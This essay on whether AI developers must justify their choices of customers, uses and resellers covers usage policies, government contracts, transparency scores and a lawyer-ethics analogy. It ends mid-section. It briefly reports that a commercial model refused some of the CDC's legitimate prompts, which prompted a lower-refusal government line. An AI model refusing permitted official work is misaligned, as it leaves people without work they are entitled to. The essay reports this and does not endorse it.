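# Whether AI developers should justify which customers and uses they serve

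## What choices are AI developers asked to justify?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading examples. Their models write software, translate, summarise files and carry out long tasks on a computer, and a student and a defence ministry can use the same model. These models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and their design alone does not determine which. Developers also affect how a model is used when they decide who may buy it, what buyers may do with it and which other firms may distribute it.

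In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two prohibited uses put AI developers' choices of customers and uses in the news. Lawyers have long argued over whether an advocate must justify taking each client or may simply point to a legal system that needs advocates. Similarly, we can ask whether an AI developer owes reasons for serving a particular customer, for a particular purpose, through a particular reseller, or whether it is enough that the product as a whole does more good than harm.

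### How a model reaches its users

A developer can only give reasons about customers it knows something about, and what it knows depends heavily on the route of sale.

The most direct way for a developer to serve users is through its own app. For example, a person types a question into Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic's systems return the answer. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps both sides of the conversation on all its consumer plans. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes how developers write a usage policy (the published rules on what customers may do) into their terms of service, and may then limit or ban an account that breaks it. The developer may still know little about who is using the app or why.

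Businesses often buy through a programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer can still block a request, but the people using the model are now the customer's users. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observed that sellers of AI services typically made few checks, if any, on customers' identities or intentions. Sellers do keep records, and OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have none of their content kept. Once a customer is approved, OpenAI's staff cannot review what the customer sends, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

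The records matter because some misuse cannot be detected from any single request. Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. It therefore requires by default that records be kept for 30 days for its most capable models, though it has offered some business customers a temporary exemption.

Other companies buy the model from a cloud provider, and how much the developer can see of their use depends on the provider. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, may store and review traffic on its AI service, Bedrock, but the developer receives none of it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also looks for breaches of the developer's rules, writes to the customer for an explanation and may suspend access. On Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic itself operates the model and processes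 the data, according to Microsoft. Google and Anthropic describe the arrangement on Google's cloud in ways that are hard to reconcile. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share data from the model Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

Bargaining explains some of this variation. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to send Anthropic their prompts and outputs for possible human review (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and shares nothing with developers. So a developer may be telling the truth when it says it cannot see what a Bedrock customer is doing, but it accepted those terms.

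A defence or analytics contractor adds another firm to the chain by building the model into its own product and selling that product to an agency, with which the developer may have no dealings. In late 2024, according to Scientific American, Anthropic made Claude available through the American data-analytics company Palantir, on a platform with clearance up to "secret". Each firm in the chain may understand little about actors even one or two steps away, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". Outsiders cannot tell how far contracts with such partners change the developer's usage policy, according to Klyman. The final customer also lacks information about risks, because firms along the chain tend to keep what they know to themselves, probably for reasons of commercial confidentiality, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026).

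Some governments get a special version of an AI model. Commercial versions can refuse official work, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 when Anthropic's commercial model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic built a separate line for national security agencies, and its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises that these models refuse less when they handle classified information. The best evidence of what a developer can see when a government uses such a model comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon work is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot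 directly see what the Pentagon does with the model. The court relied heavily on Anthropic's filings for these facts, but the government, Anthropic's opponent in the case, did not dispute them.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement. The company says its models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems it operates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved, so it can verify for itself that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. This is a seller's account of its own contract, and outsiders cannot easily test it inside a classified network. If this account is accurate, a developer can sell to a classified customer and still check how its models are used.

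### A border agency buys a model

An invented case helps separate the developer's choices. A border agency wants to read travellers' papers, such as birth certificates, employers' letters and medical notes, in dozens of languages. It buys a translation tool from a data-analytics firm, which built the tool on a frontier model that it rents through a cloud provider. A year later the firm offers an upgrade. The same model now reads each traveller's whole file and ranks the day's arrivals, and officers detain people from the top of the list.

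The developer has chosen a customer here, even if nobody at the company discussed the agency. Developers can also be far more selective. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that only approved partners may use Claude Mythos 5.2, while Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model and additional safeguards, is on general sale. Selling only to customers the developer has vetted is called trusted access.

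The developer also chose which uses to allow. It permitted translation and then, deliberately or through inattention, ranking. A developer can be wrong to allow a use even if it was right to accept the customer, since a well-run agency might still adopt an indefensible ranking system. Translation carries some risk too, because a wrong date in a translated birth certificate could get someone detained.

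The developer's choice of deployment partners, the cloud provider and the analytics firm, is the easiest to overlook, but it strongly affects what the developer can learn about the customer and the use. If the cloud provider works as Bedrock does, the developer will not see any traveller's file and may first learn of the ranking from a newspaper.

### Reasons at three levels

If asked to justify its part in this, the developer could give a product-level justification, which offers reasons for making and selling the model at all and applies them to every sale. The developer might argue that the model helps doctors, programmers and students, and that these benefits far exceed the harm. An honest calculation would count travellers whom the agency wrongly detains. But it requires no facts about this agency in particular, and one customer's upgrade will barely change the result.

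A category-level justification gives reasons for allowing or barring a whole class of customers or uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended himself at this level in February 2026 when he said that the company had never tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". For the border agency, much depends on how the developer defines the class. If the class is "government agencies", one set of reasons covers both the translation tool and the ranking upgrade. If it is "automated decisions about a person's liberty", it includes the upgrade but probably not the translation tool. The developer therefore has to defend the boundary as well as the rule, and explain why two uses on the same side of it deserve the same treatment.

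A case-level justification gives reasons for serving this customer, for this use, through this partner. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* shows what one might include. When Anthropic considers loosening its rules for a government body, it weighs the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal authority, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. For the border agency, the developer would ask how often the model misjudges files in the less common languages, whether an officer reads the file or only the score before detaining someone, and whether the traveller can appeal. The list does not mention the firm through which an agency buys, so the developer would also have to ask whether the analytics firm must report a change of use. Good answers about the translation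 use would not justify the ranking use a year later.

### Disclosure, legal rights and liability

The developer could disclose a sale without justifying it, for example by publishing the name of every agency it serves without giving its reasons. The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He argues that transparency falls short of this because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. If the border agency has sound grounds for keeping its contract secret, the developer could still justify the sale without public disclosure by answering an oversight committee's questions in private.

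A legal right to sell also doesn't explain why a developer chose to sell. If no law forbids a sale, the developer may make it, and in most cases it may also decline. A detained traveller who asks why the company sold the agency this tool learns very little from hearing that the sale was legal. The same applies to buyers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor, but that doesn't settle whether it chooses well.

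Liability concerns who must pay or face a penalty after something goes wrong. A court might hold the developer liable for a faulty ranking even though the developer had vetted the agency carefully, or might not hold a careless developer liable because two other firms stood between it and the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to keep primary responsibility with the regulated user, here the agency, while recognizing more fully how developers and integrators shape the risk. Dividing responsibility this way would give the developer a reason to be cautious, but it would not settle whether the developer should take the order.

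### To whom might a developer owe reasons?

According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), an account of accountability must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. When a developer sells AI, it is unusually unclear to whom the developer is accountable. The traveller has the most at stake, but she has no contract with the developer and may not know that a model ranked her. The officers who use the tool might want to know whether its maker thinks it fit for the job. The developer's employees built the model, and some may worry about complicity, meaning moral responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. The developer might also answer to the public, in whose name the agency detains people.

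These audiences would not accept the same reasons, because they want different information and judge by different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The traveller wants an explanation of her own case, while a voter might accept a sensible rule for border agencies in general. But Bovens was writing about public bodies, which get their power from the electorate. Private companies do not, so people also dispute whether they owe the public any reasons at all.

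### The two positions

Some people think a product-level justification is enough, provided the developer sells lawfully and under published rules. They argue that a general-purpose model has more uses than any company could review, and that the developer cannot see the uses on several routes. Even if it could see them, it would have no mandate to decide which agencies deserve good tools. Legislatures and courts set the limits on what a border agency may do, and citizens can vote out politicians who get it wrong, but they have no vote on whom a developer sells to. A supplier that demands satisfactory reasons from each customer also gains power over all of them, and customers with lawful but unpopular business are likely to suffer first. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, made this complaint bluntly in February 2026, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would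 never hold any veto power" over it. People on this side can agree that the ranking of travellers is wrong, but they would stop it by changing the law that governs the agency.

Others think a developer owes reasons for its particular choices. The programmer's faster work does nothing for the traveller in the detention cell, so it is a poor answer to her complaint. Judging a developer by its total benefit could also excuse almost any single sale, however bad, as long as the rest of the business was large enough. Developers already approve partners for their strongest models, write exceptions for selected agencies and negotiate with cloud providers over who reads the logs. If they can choose customers this carefully, they can explain their choices. Defenders of this position can limit the demand to sales where the stakes are high and the developer knows, or could easily find out, what the customer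 intends. They would also expect new reasons when the use changes, as it did when the border agency's translation tool began to rank people.

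## What do developers now say about whom they serve and why?

Developers publish long lists of forbidden uses. They explain far fewer of these rules than they publish, and rarely explain why they accepted a particular customer.

### The published rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, groups its bans under five headings and gives a short, broad reason for each. For example, "Everyone has a right to safety and security" covers terrorism, weapons development and real-money gambling. It is a good reason to forbid terrorism but barely explains the gambling rule. OpenAI gives a more specific reason for restricting the use of its outputs to train other models. It argues that a new model could gain the abilities of OpenAI's models without their safeguards. But the ban covers only models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's own, and a non-competing model could also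 lack safeguards.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists prohibitions under fifteen headings, all of which apply to every user. It gives no separate reason for any of the prohibitions, beyond the general aim of preventing "real-world harm". Anthropic does explain its extra requirements for high-risk uses such as medical advice and lending decisions. Because these uses can affect someone's health, legal rights or livelihood, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation, and the customer must disclose that AI produced it.

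Many of the bans, such as those on child abuse material, need no defence. Reasons matter more where developers disagree. For instance, OpenAI bars political campaigning, while Anthropic's section on democratic processes targets deception, voter suppression and the disruption of elections.

The two companies would also treat the border agency's ranking tool differently. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to "make or suggest" law-enforcement decisions, including decisions to detain someone. If border detention counts as law enforcement, that rules out the ranking tool even when an officer makes the final decision. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for law-enforcement uses and to have a human review high-stakes decisions about migration. It could allow the tool if it approved the agency and an officer reviewed each case. Neither company explains why its rule is better.

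Anthropic and OpenAI both also allow exceptions. Anthropic may tailor the restrictions in a contract to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI may exempt a specific partner after considering who the partner is, what it proposes to do, the safeguards, and the partner's commitments to comply. So a traveller detained by a government agency cannot tell from the published rules which ones apply to that agency.

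Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, lets the company make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. That reason could support almost any exception until Google explains how it weighed the benefits against the harms. Google's rules already barred "tracking or monitoring people without their consent" when Klyman studied them earlier that year.

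Meta released the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run. Its licence for Llama 2 forbids several uses because they risk death or bodily harm, including operating critical infrastructure and heavy machinery. That reason is clear, but the rule may be too broad. Klyman points out that a robotics company could plausibly break it by using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Meta would also have little chance of noticing. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, although its licence barred military uses. It argued that this would serve the United States and other democracies.

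### OpenAI used to approve applications

OpenAI's past rules are relevant to whether a developer can review individual uses. In 2021 its guidelines contained detailed case-by-case requirements, and developers who built applications on its models had to wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022. In November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring to catch violations.

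OpenAI's published changelog gives no reason for ending the reviews. The most likely reason is scale, since a company that expects millions of users cannot read an application from each. But it can still review the customers who worry it most, and the 2026 rules again require prior approval for two smaller groups: customers in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and firms that give others direct access to OpenAI's models.

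A firm does not fall under the second of these rules merely by building the model into its own application, so the analytics firm that supplies the border agency would probably not need approval as an intermediary. It would still need approval for the law-enforcement use.

When developers change their rules, they sometimes offer clarity as the reason. Klyman records that in January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier. OpenAI wrote in its changelog that the update made its policies "clearer" and gave more guidance on specific services. In 2025 Anthropic also said it was clarifying its language on surveillance and law enforcement, but added that it had not changed what it allowed. If that is true, clarity was a sufficient reason for Anthropic's change, but it cannot explain a decision to accept military customers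 whom the old wording excluded.

OpenAI has since given a fuller defence in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which argues that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people, defend infrastructure and respond to threats. In its principles for such partnerships, OpenAI adds that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. These are serious reasons for selling to democratic governments in general, but the second is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's power to approve or reject each national security use. If the decision belongs to democratic institutions, OpenAI still has to explain what its own approval is for.

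### Who writes the rules

Klyman's 2024 study is the fullest comparison of usage policies. He collected the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them American, from their websites, terms of service and model licences. He read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use it prohibited. This produced 127 categories, and he recorded which developers explicitly named each one.

The 30 policies varied widely in how many prohibited uses they listed. Anthropic listed 69, OpenAI 46 and Meta 44, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Twenty-six policies banned misinformation, and the same number banned harassment. Only nine developers restricted political content, and seven restricted weapons or surveillance. A shorter list can be as strict as a longer one, since all 30 policies also prohibited illegal content and one broad ban can cover many specific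 ones.

Klyman found that developers write these rules without input from users or outside partners. Large customers may be able to negotiate looser terms, but individuals cannot. He argues that developers choose their rules mostly to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. As evidence, he notes that more policies named misinformation than child abuse material, which 21 named. This is weak evidence of motive, because he counted only explicit wording, and a developer that bans illegal content has already banned child abuse material. He makes a stronger observation that many developers reuse another organisation's policy, which makes it less likely that anyone has thought about each rule, so these developers may have no reasons of their own to give.

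Published rules may also mislead outsiders. Klyman warns that a weapons maker might negotiate a private contract that permits what the public policy forbids. Regulators and the public would then rely on published terms that don't fully apply to that customer. Anthropic and OpenAI now state that they make exceptions of this kind, so readers at least know that the public rules are incomplete.

### Rules are easier to find than customers

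*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Part of the fall reflects a harder test and a different set of companies, but seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse.

Five of the questions about usage policies cover who may use the model, for what, how and how often the developer enforces its rules, and whether the rules vary by region. Companies did fairly well on these, and all 13 disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit. They did much worse on usage data (how much people use the models, and for what) and on impact (who the users are). The impact questions cover, among other things, a model's largest business customers and its five largest government contracts.

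| Company | Usage policy | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 60% | 29% |
| Google | 80% | 0% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Meta | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 69% | 25% | 29% |

The gap is clearest in Anthropic's scores. It earned every available point for disclosing its rules, but two of the seven points for disclosing who uses its models and how. Companies can do better if they choose to, as IBM and the enterprise AI company Writer did by each scoring 86% on impact. Both sell mainly to businesses, which tend to ask suppliers for more information than consumers do.

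Some companies gave reasons for withholding information. On 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive position. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

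The index, the best-known measure of AI companies' openness, gives points for publishing a rule whether or not the company defends it. Earlier editions came closer to measuring justification. Klyman reported that in 2023 only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when they enforced a policy. In 2024, seven of 14 disclosed whether they gave one. For 2025, Wan and colleagues replaced the questions about justification and appeals with ones about how often companies enforce their rules and how the rules vary by region. As a result, the index no longer records whether a customer who loses access learns why.

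### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the new approach in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

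This reason can justify some defence work, because a democracy that falls behind a hostile power may be unable to protect its citizens, and Google's help could matter. But the old pledge already allowed some defence work while ruling out technology whose main purpose is to injure people. Hassabis and Manyika gave no separate reason for weapons, so someone who accepts their argument about democracies could still ask why Google needs to build them.

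Google replaced its flat ban on weapons with a promise to judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. That could produce better decisions, because a flat ban treats a system that intercepts incoming missiles the same as one that selects people to kill. It also makes Google's conduct harder to check. Anyone could compare a contract with the old list, but outsiders cannot see how Google weighs a project's benefits and risks unless it publishes its assessments.

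Removing the pledge had little effect on what Google's customers may do. In a 2024 count, Klyman found no explicit weapons ban in Google's usage policy, even though the pledge was still in place. The pledge limited what Google itself would design and deploy, and a company can promise not to build weapons without forbidding its customers to do so.

### Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled firms

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could use them through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic then barred any organisation controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation in which such companies hold a majority stake, directly or indirectly.

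Anthropic's main reason was that these firms face "legal requirements that can compel them to share data" or cooperate with intelligence services. It added that the firms could use its models to build applications for hostile militaries, or to develop competing AI faster through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

This is a better justification than most that cover a whole category of customers, because the boundary follows from the reason. If a state can force a parent company to cooperate, and the parent controls its subsidiary, the subsidiary's address in Singapore offers little protection. The rule also means Anthropic doesn't have to guess each firm's intentions. But it gives no reason specific to any one firm. A Chinese-owned company that makes scheduling software for hospitals loses access on the same terms as one that supplies the army, and whether that is fair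 to the hospital supplier is a separate question.

Anthropic says its usage policy focuses on how people use its products and does not categorically prohibit any industry. But Anthropic also excludes some customers because of who owns them. The usage policy forbids customers from providing access that breaches a separate policy on supported regions, but someone who read only its list of forbidden uses could easily miss the ownership rule.

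### Anthropic sells through Palantir

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude on Palantir's platform. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said the arrangement would bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified settings and improve agencies' analysis and efficiency. The companies described uses such as processing large amounts of data and reviewing documents.

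These are reasons to give government analysts a capable model, but they would apply equally well to another partner. Anthropic had an obvious practical reason to choose Palantir, whose platform was already cleared for secret information. A critic of Palantir's work for police and immigration agencies would also want to know whether Anthropic had considered that work, and what it would do if Palantir's customers wanted to use Claude in a way Anthropic forbids.

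Anthropic has published exceptions for government customers. For example, it may let selected agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but it keeps its bans on designing weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking. The exceptions show which uses Anthropic would consider, but not which agencies it approved, how it reached its decisions or why it thought Palantir was a suitable intermediary.

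Some of this silence is due to secrecy, since an intelligence agency may have good reasons to hide what it does with a model. But secrecy is a poor excuse for saying so little about Palantir, because the companies had announced the partnership themselves.

### Vetted customers for the strongest models

Developers choose customers most deliberately when they think a model is too dangerous for general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for large technology companies and other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair them before attackers had similar tools.

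This reason explains both the restriction and the kind of customer Anthropic admitted, since a firm whose code runs on millions of computers can protect many people by fixing it. But many organisations maintain important software, and the reason does not settle which should come first. A small company that maintains a widely used program could argue that it needs the help more than a technology giant with its own security staff.

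OpenAI also uses trusted access. In November 2026 it limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Customers of Anthropic's more widely sold models can apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's usage policy states that each programme has eligibility criteria, but the policy does not list them.

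A company that vets applicants should have reasons on file for each decision, but outsiders see few of them. Among the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone specialised access and roughly how many users had it. Those figures would not show why a company accepted one applicant and rejected another.

### When the model refuses

A developer might answer criticism of a customer by pointing out that its model refuses harmful requests. Some developers already describe enforcement partly in terms of such refusals. In 2024 OpenAI said it used reviewers and automated systems to detect misuse, and that it warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 account of enforcement for the model o3 was much less detailed, and they quote only a line about the model declining to generate images.

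A model decides whether to refuse a request based on the text of the request, any instructions from the business that built the application, and whatever it can infer from the two. It usually cannot see the contract, the customer's record or what happens to the answer afterwards. People at the AI company decided earlier to accept the customer, using different information.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, explains how Claude should behave and why. Because Claude typically cannot verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them. If a thousand people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most want to stay safe, so Claude should answer even though one of them may be a poisoner. This is a sound way to handle messages from strangers,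 but a sales team that has signed a contract with an agency knows its customer and can ask what the agency plans to do.

Anthropic also tells Claude to follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one, but to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. This makes sense because an assistant that demanded an explanation for every instruction would be tiresome. But it means Claude often assumes that the business has good reasons. If the developer then cites Claude's cooperation as evidence that the customer is acceptable, nobody has checked whether those reasons exist.

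The border agency could send Claude each traveller's file and ask it to summarise the file and score its inconsistencies. Claude might reasonably comply, since lawyers and insurers make similar requests, or it might refuse if the instructions mentioned detention. Neither response would explain why the developer supplied the agency. Likewise, the refusals that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) encountered were not evidence that Anthropic should have declined to supply the CDC.

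The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic therefore cannot cite those models' refusals to defend its sales of Claude Gov, the model line it built for security agencies.

### Product, category and case

Developers give product-level reasons most prominently when they defend their work with governments. Google's claim that democracies should lead in AI and Anthropic's claim that Claude makes agencies more efficient would both support many different sales, because neither depends on what a particular agency intends to do. OpenAI's argument that democratic societies need AI to defend themselves is slightly narrower, since it excludes autocracies, but it covers every agency of every democratic state.

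Developers justify most of their published rules with reasons that apply to whole categories of customers or uses, and these reasons vary in quality. Anthropic explained why foreign control of a firm matters and drew the boundary of its rule to match. It also gave a reason for reserving Mythos for organisations that maintain critical software. OpenAI's reason for banning gambling is so general that it could justify banning almost anything risky.

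Developers have mostly published the questions they ask about individual cases, but not their answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each list the factors they apply to exceptions, which is evidence that both companies think individual judgement is possible and sometimes necessary. Outsiders can use these lists to ask better questions, but they can't tell whether the company applied the factors well to a particular agency.

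OpenAI's 2026 defence of its Pentagon agreement is the closest thing to a public justification of a specific case. The company published it during the dispute over the Pentagon's demand for an any-lawful-use clause, which would let the government use a model for anything the law permits. OpenAI named the customer, stated the uses it would not allow and described its safeguards, which it argued protected against misuse better than a usage policy alone. This argument is specific to the customer and conditions, so outsiders can challenge its details. OpenAI gave broader reasons for serving the Pentagon at all, citing its belief in democracy and its wish to equip the people who defend the United States.

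## Must a lawyer justify each client, or only the legal system?

Nearly everyone agrees that a legal system needs lawyers who will speak for people accused of terrible things. That need may not justify a lawyer's choice to work for a particular polluter or war criminal. Two American lawyers, Monroe Freedman and Michael Tigar, argued about this on and off for decades and came close to swapping sides.

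### Freedman and Tigar

Around 1970 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader led protests against Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, a Washington law firm that represented General Motors in a pollution case. Freedman, a law professor known for defending zealous advocacy, considered it improper for law students to picket the firm. Tigar, a trial lawyer, defended the students. In *Lawyer Shaming* (2022), the legal ethicist W. Bradley Wendel quotes Tigar's question for the firm's lawyers: "Which side are you on?" Tigar said they had to decide whether to use their talents for most Americans or for the few who owned "the instruments of pollution and repression".

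In 1993 Freedman put the question to Tigar, who was representing John Demjanjuk, a Cleveland car worker. The US government had accused Demjanjuk of being "Ivan the Terrible", a guard at the Treblinka death camp. It stripped him of his citizenship and extradited him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to death. Israel's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in July 1993, after new evidence pointed to another man. A month later, Freedman asked in a *Legal Times* column why Tigar would devote his skills to a client who "has committed mass murder of other human beings with poisonous gases".

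Tigar replied with moral reasons. He argued that someone must scrutinise how the government uses its powers, and that even people who took part in the Holocaust should have the benefit of the rule of law. These reasons would support defending almost anyone, but this case also offered a more specific one. The Justice Department had withheld evidence from the courts that Demjanjuk was not Ivan. A federal appeals court found that this was a fraud on the courts, as Tigar recalled in *Litigators' Ethics*, a 1999 lecture. A lawyer could take the case to expose that fraud without believing that Demjanjuk was innocent of everything. In 2011 a German court convicted him as an accessory to murder at a different camp, Sobibor, and he died before his appeal was over.

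Freedman argued in his column that a lawyer who chooses a client is "under a burden of public justification" (quoted in Brown, 2016, *In Defense of the Devil's Advocate*), but he didn't accuse Tigar of breaking any rule. Tigar understood the criticism to be harsher, and in his lecture he paraphrased Freedman and another critic, Alan Dershowitz, as saying of Demjanjuk, "At least he shouldn't have you as his lawyer."

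Freedman restated his position in the *Texas Law Review* in 1995. American law leaves lawyers largely free to decline a client, so he thought that taking one was a moral decision and that the public could properly challenge a lawyer to defend it. But he thought that once a lawyer had accepted a client, nobody should criticise her on moral grounds for using every lawful means to help that client. On this view, the public may ask a lawyer why she represents a tobacco company, but should not blame her for cross-examining the company's accuser harshly, as long as she does so lawfully.

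By then a judge had appointed Tigar to defend an even more hated client, Terry Nichols, whom the government had charged over the Oklahoma City bombing. In *Defending*, an essay he wrote that year, Tigar told his critics that he owed them "no duty of explanation" and that his private reasons were his to share or keep. He went on to give many of them, including the growth of American prisons, the return of the chain gang in Alabama and the history of innocent people convicted in a panic.

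In his 1999 lecture, Tigar explained why he freely gave reasons for taking cases while denying that he owed them to the public. He accepted "a responsibility to myself and to my profession to have a reason" for taking a case, but rejected any obligation to make that reason public because he thought it would turn attention to the lawyer and weaken the protection that defenders need. He and Freedman therefore agreed that "everyone deserves a lawyer" is not enough to justify taking a particular case, but disagreed about whether outsiders could insist on hearing the lawyer's further reasons.

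Tigar objected most strongly to the demand that lawyers justify their clients in criminal cases, especially when a court had appointed the lawyer. This partly reconciles his two positions, since General Motors was not facing criminal punishment. The distinction fits Nichols well, but Demjanjuk is harder to fit because his American cases concerned citizenship and extradition, although the extradition had nearly led to his execution.

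### The cab-rank rule

An English barrister can answer Freedman's question by saying she had no choice. Under the cab-rank rule, she must take any case within her competence if she is free and the fee is proper, just as the taxi at the front of a queue takes the next passenger.

Thomas Erskine gave the classic defence of the rule when he represented the radical writer Thomas Paine against a charge of seditious libel. If an advocate may decide whether to stand between the Crown and the person it accuses, he said, "from that moment the liberties of England are at an end." He worried that an accused person would face the state alone because every capable advocate had found a reason to refuse the case.

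In *Rondel v. Worsley*, a 1967 House of Lords case, a judge explained how the rule helps clients by protecting barristers from blame. No reasonable person will think less of a barrister for acting when she has to. If she could choose, her reputation might suffer, and the client might struggle to find a good barrister. The rule removes the choice on which Freedman based his demand.

In practice barristers have more choice than the rule suggests. They may turn down a case if they lack the skill or time, if they have a conflict of interest, or if the client cannot pay. The rule does not apply to solicitors, the lawyers English clients normally approach first. Barristers also get their work through clerks, who negotiate with solicitors over who gets which case. John Flood studied these clerks in the early 1980s and concluded that their sifting "effectively nullifies" the rule.

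Flood's evidence is old, and it mostly shows clerks steering work to help barristers' careers rather than barristers refusing clients on moral grounds. But it is still a problem for the argument in *Rondel*, because once people know that a barrister could have avoided a case, they are less likely to be convinced that he had to take it.

The argument also assumes that the public blames lawyers for their clients. Wendel doubted this in *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics* (2006), citing surveys in which people complained about greedy, aggressive and dishonest lawyers but hardly ever about whom they represented. His later article gives several counterexamples. In 2007 a Pentagon official suggested that corporations should make law firms choose between their corporate clients and the Guantánamo detainees they represented for free. In 2011 the firm King & Spalding agreed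 to defend the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, for the Republican-led House of Representatives. It withdrew after a gay-rights group campaigned against it and contacted its clients. Surveys can easily miss this kind of pressure, because a few organised critics and one nervous client may be enough to make a firm withdraw.

### What American lawyers may refuse

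American lawyers have no cab-rank rule. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules, which state courts adopt, with changes, as binding law for lawyers. None of the Model Rules requires a lawyer to accept someone who asks for representation.

Rule 6.2 covers lawyers whom a court appoints, usually from a list of volunteers and in criminal cases. The lawyer may ask to be excused if she finds the client or the cause so repugnant that it would probably damage her work or her relationship with the client, but disgust alone is not enough. Rule 1.16(b)(4) lets a lawyer stop representing a client who insists on something she finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with, although a court can order her to continue.

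Under Rule 1.2(b), representing a client "does not constitute an endorsement" of the client's views or activities. Wendel calls this "an exceedingly strange rule" because it doesn't require lawyers to do anything. It is meant to shape what the public thinks about lawyers, but a professional code has no authority over the public.

Freedman could accept Rule 1.2(b) completely. Nobody supposed that Tigar approved of death camps, but one can still ask why he took the case. The right to counsel doesn't answer that question either. The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people facing criminal charges, but governments have to provide one, and no particular lawyer has to volunteer. When the Harvard law professor Ronald Sullivan joined Harvey Weinstein's defence in 2019, he spoke about due process and unpopular clients. But Weinstein already had other lawyers, and as Wendel points out, Sullivan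 never explained why Weinstein would have lacked due process without him.

### Promises and the fourth strike

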